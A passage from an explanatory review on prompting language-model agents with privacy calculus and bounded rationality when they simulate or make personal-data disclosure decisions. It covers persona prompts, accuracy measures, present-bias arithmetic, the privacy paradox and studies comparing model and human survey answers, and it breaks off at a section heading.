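# Privacy calculus and bounded rationality as instructions for language-model agents making disclosure decisions

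## Disclosure decisions and the instructions that shape them

A disclosure decision is a choice to reveal, withhold or falsify personal information when someone asks for it. For example, a coupon service's sign-up page might ask for a real name and mobile number in exchange for discounts texted whenever the phone is near a participating shop. A visitor can fill in the form truthfully, make something up, or close the page. This example combines two scenarios that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, gave to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT: a sign-up page that a person could complete with real or fake details, and a mobile coupon service that a person could join or decline.

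Now let a language model make the choice. If its instructions put privacy above everything else, the reasoning is short. A phone number lets companies match records about the same person, the location data would show where that person shops, and no discount can make up for this, because under such an instruction nothing can. The model closes the page. (False details would protect the person too, but the coupons come by text, so a false number defeats the purpose of signing up.)

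An instruction to get as much benefit as possible leads to an equally short argument for disclosure. The model weighs the value of the coupons against the half minute it takes to fill in the form, and leaves out risk. It then enters the real name and number and ticks every category of shop.

An instruction to weigh everyday trade-offs gives the model more to consider, such as whether the person already uses the shop and whether the form is quick. The service needs a phone number to send its texts but has no obvious need for a full name, so the model might give the real number and an invented name. It might also sign up truthfully because the page looks like dozens of others, or put the matter off because the discounts seem hardly worth it. Its answer may well change if the shop is an unknown company instead of a familiar supermarket, whereas a model that maximises privacy or benefit would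 answer as before. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) includes the same contrast in one of its instructions, which asks the model for the answer a particular person would reach after weighing benefits and risks, "not the answer a privacy-maximizing or utility-maximizing agent would give".

Everyday instructions like these draw on two theories of human behaviour. According to privacy calculus, people disclose information when the benefits they expect outweigh the risks they perceive. According to bounded rationality, people decide with limited time, information and attention, and so rely on shortcuts. Researchers have turned both theories into text that a model receives before it decides. It is still unclear how far that text makes a model decide as people do, or whether it should decide that way when the phone number belongs to a real user.

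### Where the instruction sits

A language-model agent is usually a language model that can act, for example by searching a mailbox, filling in a form or querying a database. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes it as a model running in a loop, in which it decides what to do next, does it, looks at the result, and repeats until the task is finished. Research on simulated behaviour uses the word more loosely. For Li and colleagues, an agent is a language model that is given a persona and a stimulus and responds once, without tools or further steps. Both senses are common in the literature on privacy, so a result about an "agent" may concern either one.

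A persona is the description of a person that a model is told to answer as. The simplest version in Li and colleagues' experiments lists only sex, age, education and income. Richer versions add a paragraph of biography with a name, a job, hobbies and family, and some also describe how the person feels about privacy. These people are invented, whereas Flemings and Annavaram base their personas on real survey participants and include the participants' questionnaire answers, for instance about how often they use chatbots and how much they worry about companies collecting data.

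For the coupon decision, a prompt in the style of Li and colleagues would have these parts:

1. A role: respond as this person would in real life, and not as an AI.
2. A persona: for example a 34-year-old man with a bachelor's degree and an income of $55,000.
3. A scenario: the coupon service, what it asks for and what it offers.
4. A list of numbered actions: sign up, or decline.

Finally, the standard prompt asks the model to think step by step and pick one number. To test their theory-based instruction, Li and colleagues append text about how people ordinarily make such choices. This text is the frame, an instruction on how to reason about a decision that does not specify which option to choose. Flemings and Annavaram put their frame between the persona and the task, under the heading of a "privacy decision lens", and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

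Because only the frame differs between the two prompts, it is the natural explanation if a model declines the coupons under the standard prompt and signs up when the frame is added, provided the model's answers don't vary that much between runs anyway. In both studies, however, the standard prompt already includes an instruction to answer realistically as a specific person. The comparison therefore measures what a theory adds to that instruction, and can't show how the theory would affect a model that was simply asked to decide.

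Many privacy instructions are not frames in this sense. "Never give out a phone number" rules out disclosure in advance. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source that is sufficient for the task. The model still has to judge which sources are sufficient, but the instruction sets the order of preference among them.

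The distinction is not sharp, though. Li and colleagues' frame describes it as normal to go along with a request that feels clear, familiar and low-effort, and equally natural to hesitate when a request feels vague or unnecessary. The frame names no option, but a model that reads it and then receives a short form from a well-known shop has had a fairly strong hint to comply. When a frame changes a model's answers, it may have changed the reasoning, or it may only have made the model more likely to say "yes" or "no", and we cannot tell which by counting answers alone.

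### Predicting people and acting for them

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) names two reasons to give a model such a frame: to run large privacy studies cheaply, and to align autonomous agents with what an individual user wants.

In a study, the model acts as a simulated participant, using a persona to answer a survey or scenario in place of a human subject. Human studies are slow and expensive, and people answer carelessly when they tire of repeated privacy questions. Designers also want to find privacy problems before release, while the product is still easy to change. Flemings and Annavaram describe a practitioner who is building a healthcare assistant and wants to know whether users would accept it sharing their mental-health information with relatives, clinicians or government agencies. They suggest using simulated answers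 early in the design and studies with people closer to release.

A delegated agent handles a real user's data on that user's behalf. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The restaurant asks for the user's phone number, and the agent has to allow the request, deny it, or pass it to the user. Passing on every request would be safe, but it would defeat the purpose of delegating, because frequent interruptions wear users out until they stop paying attention.

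The same frame can suit a simulated participant and be wrong for a delegated agent. If most people give a shop their phone number for coupons because the form is short and the shop looks familiar, and many later regret it, a simulated participant should give the number too, since the designer wants to know what people will do, mistakes included. It is much less clear that a delegated agent should, because its user may have wanted an agent precisely to avoid hurried decisions. The agent can also read the whole privacy policy in a second or two, so the shortage of time and attention that explains much of human behaviour is a poor reason for it to behave the same way.

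An agent that treats every request as a threat will fail at ordinary errands, and a user who is happy to give a phone number for a table reservation has a legitimate preference that the agent should follow. Weighing benefit against risk, as in privacy calculus, therefore seems right for a delegated agent, but copying the shortcuts people take under bounded rationality does not. The two theories may need to be judged separately, even though researchers sometimes combine them.

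The consequences also differ. No real data is disclosed when a simulated participant signs up, but when a delegated agent does, a company receives the user's phone number, and the user may not find out until the texts arrive. Falsifying information is more awkward still, because a simulation only reproduces a human habit, whereas a delegated agent that types a false name into a form deceives someone on its user's behalf. Lahjouji and Colaco add that delegated agents often hold broader permissions than any single task needs, so a bad decision can have effects well beyond the form.

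Most of the direct evidence on these frames comes from simulations in which models answer in place of people. In such simulations, Li and colleagues tested one frame that combines the two theories, and Flemings and Annavaram tested each theory separately. The experiments on delegated agents mostly test other kinds of guidance. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues compared prompts containing general privacy norms with prompts containing the user's own past decisions. Biéchy and colleagues found that the plain privacy instruction alone reduced agents' use of confidential sources by only about one percentage point, from an average of 30% of runs. Although they tested a different instruction, their result is a reason not to assume that a paragraph of advice will affect what an agent does with its tools.

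### Matching the crowd and matching the person

How good a simulation is depends on whether it is compared with a group or with individuals. Population-level alignment is how closely the pooled answers of many simulated participants match published results for a human group. Individual-level accuracy is how often a model gives the same answer as a particular person. A simulation can have high population-level alignment even if its individual-level accuracy is low.

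Suppose 100 people see the coupon page, and 60 give their real details while 40 decline. A simulation of the same 100 people can match these totals exactly and still be wrong about who disclosed. In the worst case, it predicts that all 40 refusers disclose, along with only 20 of the 60 real disclosers, so it is right about 20 people and wrong about 80. If it assigns its 60 disclosures at random, it will be right on average about 36 of the disclosers (60% of 60) and 16 of the refusers (40% of 40), or 52 people in all.

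A model can fail in the opposite way by answering "disclose" for everybody. It is then right about 60 people, which beats the random simulation, but it predicts that nobody will decline. A common measure of population-level error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the simulated and real shares for each option. Here both gaps are 0.40, so the distance is 0.40, where 0 would be a perfect match.

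| Simulation of the 100 people | Simulated disclosures | Total variation distance | People predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right total, worst possible assignment | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Right total, random assignment | 60 | 0 | 52 on average |
| Everyone discloses | 100 | 0.40 | 60 |
| Every person right | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Real simulations can also become more accurate about individuals while matching the population less well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, had models predict people's party preferences, religious views, attitudes to immigration and reactions to a company scandal, adding information about each person in steps. In 26% of the steps, accuracy about individuals and the match with the population moved in opposite directions. In one such step on the immigration question, a model became better at predicting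 individuals, but the share of its predictions in the "quite good" category rose from 35% to 44%, though only 31% of the real respondents had chosen it. None of these tasks was about privacy, but the same divergence is arithmetically possible on any topic.

Simulating more people doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues found that the population-level error stopped falling at around 50 to 100 simulated individuals and stayed above zero, whereas with samples of real respondents it kept shrinking towards zero as the samples grew. A designer who runs 10,000 personas through the coupon page gets a very stable estimate that may still be wrong.

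Individual-level accuracy figures are meaningful only when compared with a baseline. *Digital twins* are models that receive detailed data about one real person and then answer as that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that they had an average individual-level accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Twins that had only demographic information scored 0.746, so the other personal details added almost nothing to accuracy.

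Whether an agent's predictions need to be accurate for a population or for each individual depends on the task. The designer of the coupon page mainly needs to know what share of visitors will decline, so errors about particular people do no harm if they cancel out. A delegated agent acts for one user, so signing up someone who would have declined is an error even if 60% of people would have signed up. Li and colleagues score only population-level alignment, Flemings and Annavaram score the match with individual people, and Fawaz and colleagues report both. A frame could therefore raise scores in the first of these studies and leave them unchanged in the second, and both results could be correct.

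## What privacy calculus and bounded rationality predict

*Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies, traces privacy calculus to Laufer and Wolfe, who in 1977 described a "calculus of behavior" to explain what people reveal about themselves offline. In this early version, the harms of disclosure lie in the future and are hard to foresee. Someone who tells a colleague about an illness today does not know how much control they will have over that information in ten years, or how it will be used and judged as technology and attitudes change.

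Culnan and Armstrong applied the idea to companies and their customers in 1999. They found that when a company had told customers it followed fair information practices, privacy concerns did not distinguish those who were willing to be profiled from those who were not. They attributed this to trust, because fair procedures give customers a reason to rely on strangers whose conduct they cannot check.

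*An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (Dinev and Hart, 2006) gave the theory the form that most later studies use. Its basic rule weighs expected benefit against perceived risk, both of which are beliefs. If a coupon company sells every phone number it collects and a visitor doesn't know this, the sale doesn't enter the visitor's calculation.

Dinev and Hart surveyed 369 people about their willingness to give the personal information that online purchases require. Perceived risk (how likely the recipient is to misuse the information) and privacy concern (worry about losing control of it) hold people back. Trust in the internet and personal interest in what it offers push the other way, and Dinev and Hart found that these two together can outweigh the perceived risk. In simplified form, the model is a weighted sum:

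willingness to disclose = a × interest + b × trust − c × perceived risk − d × privacy concern

The weights a to d come from fitting the model to people's survey answers, and they differ between populations. *Privacy calculus model in e-commerce* (2006) compared Italy and the United States and found that trust in institutions and privacy concern both had weaker links with online shopping in Italy. A prompt that tells a language model to weigh benefits against risks doesn't include these weights, so the language model has to supply its own.

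Trust is added to benefit in this sum, but it could also play other roles. A visitor who trusts the supermarket may think misuse less likely, so trust lowers the perceived risk. *Personalizing Smart Home Privacy Protection With Individuals' Regulatory Focus* (Ghaiumy Anaraky, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a third possibility, that trust is a mental shortcut. On this view, a familiar name makes people less sensitive to further information, and the visitor stops assessing the risk instead of assessing it as low. This shortcut belongs to bounded rationality rather than privacy calculus, so the word "trust" in a prompt can fit either theory.

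### How well the calculus predicts disclosure

*Perceived Risks and Benefits of Online Self-Disclosure* (Bauer and Schiffinger, 2016) pooled 38 studies from 13 countries to calculate how strongly beliefs about risks and beliefs about benefits each correlate with disclosure. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Belief | Mean correlation with disclosure | 95% confidence interval |
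|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Trust | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Perceived risk | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Privacy concern | −0.06 | −0.12 to 0.00 |

All four beliefs correlate with disclosure in the direction the theory predicts, but only weakly. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in disclosure between people that is associated with the belief, which is 9% for benefits, 1% for perceived risk and less than half a percent for privacy concern. Knowing only how worried a person is about privacy would hardly improve a guess about what that person discloses.

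The correlations depend on how much people differ in each belief as well as how much weight they give it, so they don't quite show that people give benefits three times the weight of risks. If everyone thought a website equally risky, perceived risk could not correlate with disclosure, however much it mattered to each person. Bauer and Schiffinger also included only studies of disclosure to a crowd, mostly on social networks, and excluded disclosure to companies. Perceived risk may well count for more when a retailer asks for a phone number than when someone posts a holiday photo.

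Results varied across the individual studies far more than chance would explain, and culture accounts for some of the variation. The correlation between expected benefits and disclosure was weaker in countries that score higher on discomfort with uncertainty, falling from about 0.30 to 0.22 with a one-standard-deviation increase in that score. A persona that gives age and income but no country leaves out this cultural difference.

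The largest synthesis so far, *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (Luu and Harrison, 2026), draws on 305 empirical papers to compare 24 possible causes of privacy concern and seven consequences. Features of the situation, such as how sensitive the information is and how much control people feel they have, had stronger effects than age, gender or personality. This is a problem for simulations that use the simplest personas, which consist of little except demographic facts.

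### Simon and the good-enough option

Herbert Simon set out the ideas behind bounded rationality in 1955, though he was not writing about privacy. He objected to the economists' picture of a person who knows every option, can calculate what each will lead to, and picks the best. He proposed instead a person who examines options one at a time and judges each satisfactory or unsatisfactory, an approach he soon afterwards named satisficing. For instance, a house seller decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without working out whether a better one will come next month. This threshold can rise when good offers come easily and fall when they don't.

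On the coupon page, a satisficer might ask only whether the company looks legitimate and whether the form is short. If both are true, the visitor signs up without comparing the risk of misuse with the value of the coupons.

*Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (Acquisti, 2004) challenges the assumption that people make privacy decisions rationally, starting with what a fully rational person would have to calculate. For each way of completing a transaction, with or without protective technology, the person needs to know the value of keeping the information private, the probability of keeping it private, the value and probability of completing the transaction, and the cost of the technology. They then choose the option with the highest total value or abandon the transaction. Acquisti calls this calculation a road map that no human could use, because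 people lack the information, could not process it if they had it, and might still act against their own conclusion.

*Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005) looked for these obstacles in a survey of 119 people, mostly young and all with some higher education. Incomplete information was common. Asked for a range they were 95% sure contained the number of identity-theft victims in the United States, 64% gave one that was too narrow, and most of them underestimated the risk.

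Limited attention affected how respondents answered a question about an online credit-card purchase. When asked who besides the merchant had data about the transaction, 34.5% answered "nobody". They surely knew that their bank processes card payments, but they did not think of it. Some respondents also believed that secure transactions were private, and 41% of those with high privacy concerns admitted that they rarely read privacy policies.

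Acquisti and Grossklags argue that shortcuts are usually reasonable and do not necessarily turn out worse than a full calculation. For many people, reading the whole privacy policy before joining a coupon scheme would take more effort than the coupons are worth.

### Present bias

The remaining obstacle, acting against one's own conclusion, needs some arithmetic. Economists ordinarily assume that people value a future gain or loss a little less for each period they have to wait, and multiply it by a time discount δ (delta) for every period. Present bias adds a second factor, β (beta), which reduces everything that is not happening right now by the same proportion:

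value today = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the gain or loss now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the gains or losses in later periods. If β is 1, the person has no present bias. As β falls towards 0, the person cares less about later periods.

In an illustrative example, a shop offers a benefit worth 2 now in exchange for a phone number. The number has a 0.1 probability of causing a harm of 30 in the next period, and the time discount factor is 0.9. The discounted expected harm is 30 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so the person refuses. With a present-bias factor of 0.7, the harm is weighted at 0.7 × 2.7 = 1.89, which is less than 2, so the person discloses. The person discloses whenever the present-bias factor is below 2 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.74.

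The same person will give a different answer when the choice is still one period away. Present bias then discounts both the benefit and the harm, because both are in the future, so the harm again looks larger than the benefit. The table adds this case and that of someone without present bias who wrongly believes that the probability of harm is 0.05.

| Person and moment of decision | Benefit as valued | Expected cost as valued | Choice |
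|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias, deciding now | 2.00 | 2.70 | Refuse |
| Present bias of 0.7, deciding now | 2.00 | 1.89 | Disclose |
| Present bias of 0.7, asked one period ahead | 1.26 | 1.70 | Refuse |
| No present bias, underestimates the probability | 2.00 | 1.35 | Disclose |

Two of these people disclose, and watching them fill in the form would not reveal their different reasons. Telling them the true probability would, because the person who underestimated it would change their mind, while the present-biased person, who already knew it, would still disclose. This is why Acquisti argues that more information and awareness will not be enough to protect people's privacy.

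Acquisti's example is a supermarket loyalty card over four periods. Joining brings an immediate discount worth 2 but costs 1 in each later period, because the shop uses the data to charge that customer more. Joining in the first period therefore yields 2 − 3 = −1, while waiting until the third yields 2 − 1 = 1. To someone with a present-bias factor of 0.5 and no other discounting, joining now seems worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, the same as joining in the third period (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). That person sees no reason to wait and joins now, at a net loss of 1.

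Putting off protection can be worse. In another of Acquisti's examples, privacy software costs 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 8 in the third, while going without it brings expected costs of 7, 9 and 15 in the period after each decision. Present bias halves these later costs to 3.5, 4.5 and 7.5, so the software always seems too expensive today, even to someone who judges the risk correctly. A person who doesn't foresee this pattern never buys the software and ends up facing the expected cost of 15, while one who does foresee it buys in the second period, still later than ideal.

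Acquisti and Grossklags tested their respondents for present bias using choices unrelated to privacy. About 44% discounted in a present-biased way, 40% were consistent over time, and the rest fit neither description. If this small, educated sample is representative, a frame that describes everyone as impatient would misdescribe a large minority.

Present bias can also reduce disclosure, because it favours whatever pays off first. Suppose filling in the coupon form takes effort worth 1 now and the discounts are worth 1.3 in the next period. A person without present bias values the discounts at 1.17 today and signs up. A person with a present-bias factor of 0.7 values them at only 0.82 and puts off the form, so the shop gets no phone number even though the person never considered privacy.

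### Where the two theories part

Privacy calculus and bounded rationality predict the same behavior in much of everyday life. If a well-known shop offers a decent discount for an email address, someone who weighs the benefit against the risk will give the address, and so will someone who only glances at the logo. To tell the theories apart, researchers need situations where their predictions differ.

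| What changes | Privacy calculus | Bounded rationality |
|---|---|---|
| The possible harm grows, and the page looks the same | Disclosure falls | Disclosure falls late or not at all |
| The logo or wording changes, and the real risk stays the same | No change, unless people now perceive a different risk or benefit | Disclosure changes |
| Routine, low-effort requests pile up | People refuse once the added risk exceeds the benefit | People go on accepting |
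| The moment of decision arrives after people have stated their concern | They disclose if the benefit is large enough | They disclose more than they said they would, above all when the harm is delayed |

Present bias and satisficing predict different responses to stakes. In the illustrative example, a person without present bias refuses to disclose once the possible harm exceeds about 22. With a present-bias factor (β) of 0.7, the limit rises to about 32. A present-biased person therefore still responds to the stakes, and decides differently from an unbiased person only when the harm falls between these figures. A satisficer who looks only at the length of the form does not respond to the stakes at all. If a model's answers stay the same when a scenario's possible harm rises from a few unwanted texts to identity theft, satisficing could explain it, but present bias could do so only if β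 were very small.

Cues that leave the real risk unchanged should distinguish the theories more clearly. Acquisti argues in *Nudging Privacy* that many subtle influences can change how people value their data, because the consequences of disclosure are so hard to estimate. Researchers have used gift cards, feelings of control, peer norms and interface design to test this on people. Ghaiumy Anaraky and colleagues described a real program, which shows what household devices send over the internet, to 236 people as either "privacy enhancing" or "privacy preserving", and changed little else. People whose main aim in life is to avoid losses trusted the program more under the "preserving" label and were in turn more likely to install it. When the program was labelled "enhancing", people who mainly seek gains had more thoughts in favour of using it.

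The result is compatible with both theories. It seems to support bounded rationality because the program was the same in both cases. It also fits privacy calculus, which is about perceived benefits and risks, because a label can change perceptions. Ghaiumy Anaraky and colleagues describe part of the effect this way: the label altered how people judged the benefits, and that judgment then favoured the tool. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would also need to measure what people perceive. If a new logo raised disclosure while perceived risk, benefit and trust stayed the same, the result would be hard to explain with privacy calculus.

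Routine requests matter because small disclosures add up. Acquisti and Grossklags asked respondents how likely it was that a stranger could identify someone from their date of birth, sex and postcode alone, and 69% put the probability at 50% or less. They compare this with Latanya Sweeney's estimate that these three facts may uniquely identify 87% of Americans. A person who gives a birth date to one shop and a postcode to another can judge each request harmless and still be easy to identify afterwards. Someone weighing the decision carefully would consider what is already known about them, but bounded rationality predicts that most people look at each request by itself.

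Present bias also predicts that the gap between concern and behaviour will vary with timing, with people protecting themselves more against immediate nuisances than against distant harm. Acquisti and Grossklags found a pattern of this kind. About half of their respondents screened their calls or had joined a do-not-call list, which bring relief almost at once, but 82% had never put an alert on their credit report to guard against identity theft. A third of those who had never used an alert did not know that alerts existed, so ignorance explains part of the difference. Still, only about a quarter of all respondents who knew about alerts had used one. Acquisti and Grossklags acknowledge that doubts about whether the alerts work could also explain this low figure.

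### Is the privacy paradox a paradox?

The privacy paradox is the gap between how concerned people say they are about privacy and what they disclose. For example, in the same survey, 87.5% of people who were highly concerned about companies collecting their name and address had signed up for a supermarket loyalty card with their real details.

Researchers have used both theories to explain the gap, and *Of Guardians, Cynics, and Pragmatists*, an interview study with German internet users, introduces them side by side as explanations. According to privacy calculus, concerned people join because the discount outweighs the risk for them, while bounded rationality explains that they join because they are in a hurry, don't know what the shop does with the data, or do what they did last time.

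Some scholars reply that the gap between people's privacy concerns and their behavior needs no explanation. One argument is that people weigh concern against the benefits of disclosing, so concern alone does not predict what they will do. Likewise, knowing that someone dislikes spending money does not tell us whether they will buy a coat, since that also depends on how cold they are. *The Theory of Privacy Interests* (Brown, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that questions about concern mostly capture how people judge risks, which does not explain why some people protect themselves while others with similar concerns do nothing.

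Bounded rationality gives another reason to deny that the gap between people's privacy preferences and their actions is a paradox. *Rationality, Disclosure, and the "Privacy Paradox"* points out that the gap is puzzling only if we assume that people make rational disclosure decisions. If we expect haste and clever page design to affect behaviour, a mismatch between preference and action is normal.

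Measurement is another problem, because researchers often ask people about privacy in general and then try to predict one particular act. Peng and colleagues checked whether studies had measured costs and disclosure in the same dimension. A study has a mismatch if, for example, it pairs worries about data collection with sharing feelings with friends rather than with disclosure of data. Of the studies that found no significant relationship between costs and disclosure, 66% had a mismatch, compared with 32% of those that found one. This suggests that poor measurement hides a real relationship in many studies. It can't be the full explanation, since about a third of the studies without a significant relationship had measured both in the same dimension.

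The sharpest dispute is over *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users* (Yu and colleagues, 2020), which covers 104 studies and about 42,000 people. Perceived risk reduced both intended and actual disclosure. Privacy concern reduced intended disclosure but had no significant effect on actual disclosure, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the privacy paradox exists.

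Dienlin and Sun, in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, contest this conclusion. They fault the logic of the hypothesis tests, call some of the results erroneous or implausible, and object that Yu and colleagues relied only on the direct effect of concern on behaviour. The last objection seems strong. Concern could affect behaviour indirectly, by reducing people's intention to disclose. If so, a statistical model that already accounts for intention may find no direct effect even though worried people disclose less.

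The loyalty-card figure of 87.5% has a similar weakness, because its meaning depends on how many unconcerned people joined with their real details. If 97% of them did, concern kept some people away, but if 87.5% did, concern made no difference. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2017) reviewed studies on both sides and attributed their disagreement to differences in method, context and the definition of "paradox". The correlation of −0.06 in Bauer and Schiffinger's analysis is consistent with a weak relationship between privacy concern and disclosure, much weaker than survey respondents or researchers might expect.

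In a simulation, a model that is given a persona who is "very worried about companies collecting data" and declines every request is probably giving concern far more weight than people do. A model that ignored the description would be closer to the correlation between concern and disclosure seen in people.

### Can the calculus be wrong?

A more basic objection to privacy calculus than the paradox is that it can explain any choice after the fact, so it doesn't predict which choice a person will make. Suppose a visitor gives a shop their phone number for a ten-cent discount. Under the theory, the visitor must have valued the discount or thought the risk tiny. If the visitor had refused, the risk must have seemed larger than ten cents. Because benefit and risk are whatever the person perceives, some values will always fit the choice.

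Researchers can test the privacy calculus by measuring people's perceptions before they choose. They ask people how useful the coupons seem and how likely misuse is, write down a prediction, and then see who signs up. These predictions sometimes fail. Peng and colleagues report that perceived costs, in particular, do not reliably predict disclosure. Researchers can also run an experiment in which they tell half the visitors that the shop sells phone numbers, check that these visitors perceive more risk, and see whether fewer of them sign up.

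This reply works, but the falsifiable version is also the one with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.30. Many of its tests are also weaker than they look. Under the rule, disclosure depends on the difference between benefit and risk, but the usual statistical method estimates a separate effect for each, as Peng and colleagues note in discussing work by Kezer and others. A finding that benefits raise disclosure and risks lower it is therefore compatible with people weighing the two, but also with people responding to whichever one they happen to notice.

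Mismatched measurement can also become an excuse. If a study finds no effect of perceived risk and the theory's defenders only then argue that the questions measured the wrong dimension, they have saved the theory after the fact, much as predicted in the objection. Researchers can avoid this by deciding which measures belong together before they collect the data.

Bounded rationality has the same problem, because its many biases can explain most outcomes. Optimism can explain why people disclose too much, and loss aversion can explain why they disclose too little. Acquisti and Grossklags acknowledge that not every factor need be present in every decision. Present bias is the most testable of these biases, because a researcher can estimate a person's β from choices about money or chores and then predict whether that person will give away data for an immediate reward.

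### What follows for a prompt that uses both theories

A prompt based on privacy calculus normally instructs the model to weigh the benefits and risks as the person would perceive them. Nobody measures these perceptions separately, so this version of the theory cannot be falsified. If the model discloses, a researcher can always conclude that the benefits seemed larger, and the model will readily write a paragraph saying so. To test whether the model weighed anything, the researcher would have to vary the benefit and the risk in the scenario and check whether its answers change accordingly.

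Adding bounded rationality to the same prompt makes this harder. Suppose the coupon page can look familiar or unfamiliar, and one sentence in the scenario states either that the company keeps phone numbers to itself or that it sells them. The theories then predict the following, assuming that the coupons are worth a small risk but not a large one:

| | Familiar-looking page | Unfamiliar-looking page |
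|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the numbers | Both: disclose | Calculus: disclose. Shortcuts: hesitate |
| Company sells the numbers | Calculus: refuse. Shortcuts: disclose | Both: refuse |

In two of the four cases, a prompt that combines the theories gives the model conflicting advice, so whatever the model does will agree with half of its instructions. Its choice then depends on the prompt's wording. Li and colleagues' frame mostly names cues, such as familiarity and low effort, rather than consequences, so it probably pushes the model towards the shortcut in these cases. In the other two cases the theories agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which one helped. Researchers who want to know which theory improved a simulation have to test them in separate prompts, or at least report the conflicting cases separately.

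Most of the distortions that Acquisti describes lead people to disclose too much. If reading about them simply made a model answer "yes" more often, the model would appear to succeed wherever most people disclose. Requests that people neglect or put off, such as sign-ups that take effort now and bring rewards later, would be a fairer test, because in those cases the distortions lead people to answer "no".

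A prompt also has to specify whether the agent should predict what a person would say in a survey or what they would do at the checkout. Present bias predicts that these will differ even if the person's beliefs stay the same. A simulated participant that reproduces stated intentions may match the results of a study of intentions but not those of a study of behaviour, and describing the person in more detail would not fix this.

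With a delegated agent, the difference raises the question of which of the user's wishes should count. In the illustrative example, the present-biased person refuses when asked one period ahead but discloses when the offer is on the screen. People instruct agents ahead of time. An agent that weighs the benefit of 2 against the expected cost of 2.7 will keep the phone number private, as its user wanted when giving the instruction. An agent that also copies the user's present bias will disclose it, as the user would have done when the offer appeared.

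## How models weigh privacy when not told how

Three studies compare models with people without telling the models to apply privacy calculus or bounded rationality. In *(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?*, Cheng and Wang (2025) tested whether models could replace human subjects in privacy research. In *Generative AI for Surveys on Payment Apps*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Takahashi and Park (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer a Dutch questionnaire 10,000 times. In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) gave ten models questionnaires about privacy, helping others and sharing data for public health. GPT-4o and most of the ten models are several generations old, so current models may make the same errors to a different degree.

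### More concern than people express

Cheng and Wang found that models often express more concern about privacy than people do. The Dutch questionnaire from Brits and Jonker's *The Use of Financial Apps* (2023) gives an idea of how much more. They surveyed 2,465 people in the Netherlands in November 2022 about services including PayPal and Apple Pay.

Brits and Jonker calculated two scores from 1 to 5 for payment apps. The benefit score averages people's agreement that such an app is useful, easy and enjoyable. The risk score covers seven kinds of misuse, such as the company selling the data or a hacker stealing it. People rated how threatening each would be and how likely it was to happen to them within 12 months:

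risk score = average over the seven cases of (severity + likelihood) ÷ 2

Averaging severity and likelihood is cruder than multiplying them to get an expected harm. A devastating misuse that someone considers very unlikely (5 and 1) scores 3, the same as a moderately bad and moderately likely one (3 and 3).

Takahashi and Park put the same questions to GPT-4o. Each prompt asked the model to create a persona living in the Netherlands, including sex, an age within a given range, and whether the person used a payment app. The ages and the share of app users matched the Dutch sample. The simulated participants' average benefit score was 3.07, fairly close to the human average of 3.25, but their average risk score was 3.97, compared with 3.41 for the human participants. If the simulated risk scores follow a bell curve, about 97% of them are above the Dutch median.

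The questionnaire also sorts people into three types devised by the privacy researcher Alan Westin. Fundamentalists agree that citizens have lost control of their data and doubt that companies and laws protect it. Unconcerned people think the opposite, and everyone else is a pragmatist. Of the Dutch respondents, 30% were fundamentalists and 8% were unconcerned. GPT-4o produced 40% fundamentalists and only four unconcerned people in 10,000.

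Takahashi and Park then moved the personas to the United States, where surveys find people more willing to share data than the Dutch. The share of privacy fundamentalists rose to 73%. The model therefore didn't reproduce the difference between the countries, and exaggerated Dutch caution can't explain its excess concern. Takahashi and Park suspect that training on human feedback, which discourages careless answers about privacy, also makes simulated people more worried, but outside users of the model can't test this.

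Chen and colleagues' results are more mixed. Of the nine models whose averages they list, six scored above the human reference for privacy concern and three below it.

Models that expressed more concern about privacy did not reliably share less. Cheng and Wang found that models share more than people in real scenarios, and described response patterns resembling both privacy calculus and the privacy paradox. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo also scored clearly above the human references on both concern and sharing. If people already disclose more than their stated concern suggests, models that express more concern and share more have an even wider gap between the two.

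That last comparison deserves little weight, because the human reference for sharing is unreliable. It comes from *Would You Sacrifice Your Privacy to Protect Public Health?* (Kokkoris and Kamleitner, 2020), which surveyed 298 US residents in May 2020. On scales from 1 to 7, they averaged 3.95 for willingness to sacrifice privacy and 3.38 for willingness to accept surveillance in future. They had already accepted an average of 0.24 out of seven measures, such as wearing a tracking bracelet. Chen and colleagues added 1 to this count, treated it as a rating and averaged the three figures to get 2.86. Without the count, the human figure would be 3.67. The models instead rated how far they agreed that they had worn a tracking bracelet, which is an odd question for a model without a persona.

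The human reference figure for helpfulness has a similar problem, because it comes from six questions about responsibility during the pandemic, while the models answered 16 questions about helping people in general. Chen and colleagues' finding that models are less prosocial than people therefore has little support.

### Less variety than people show

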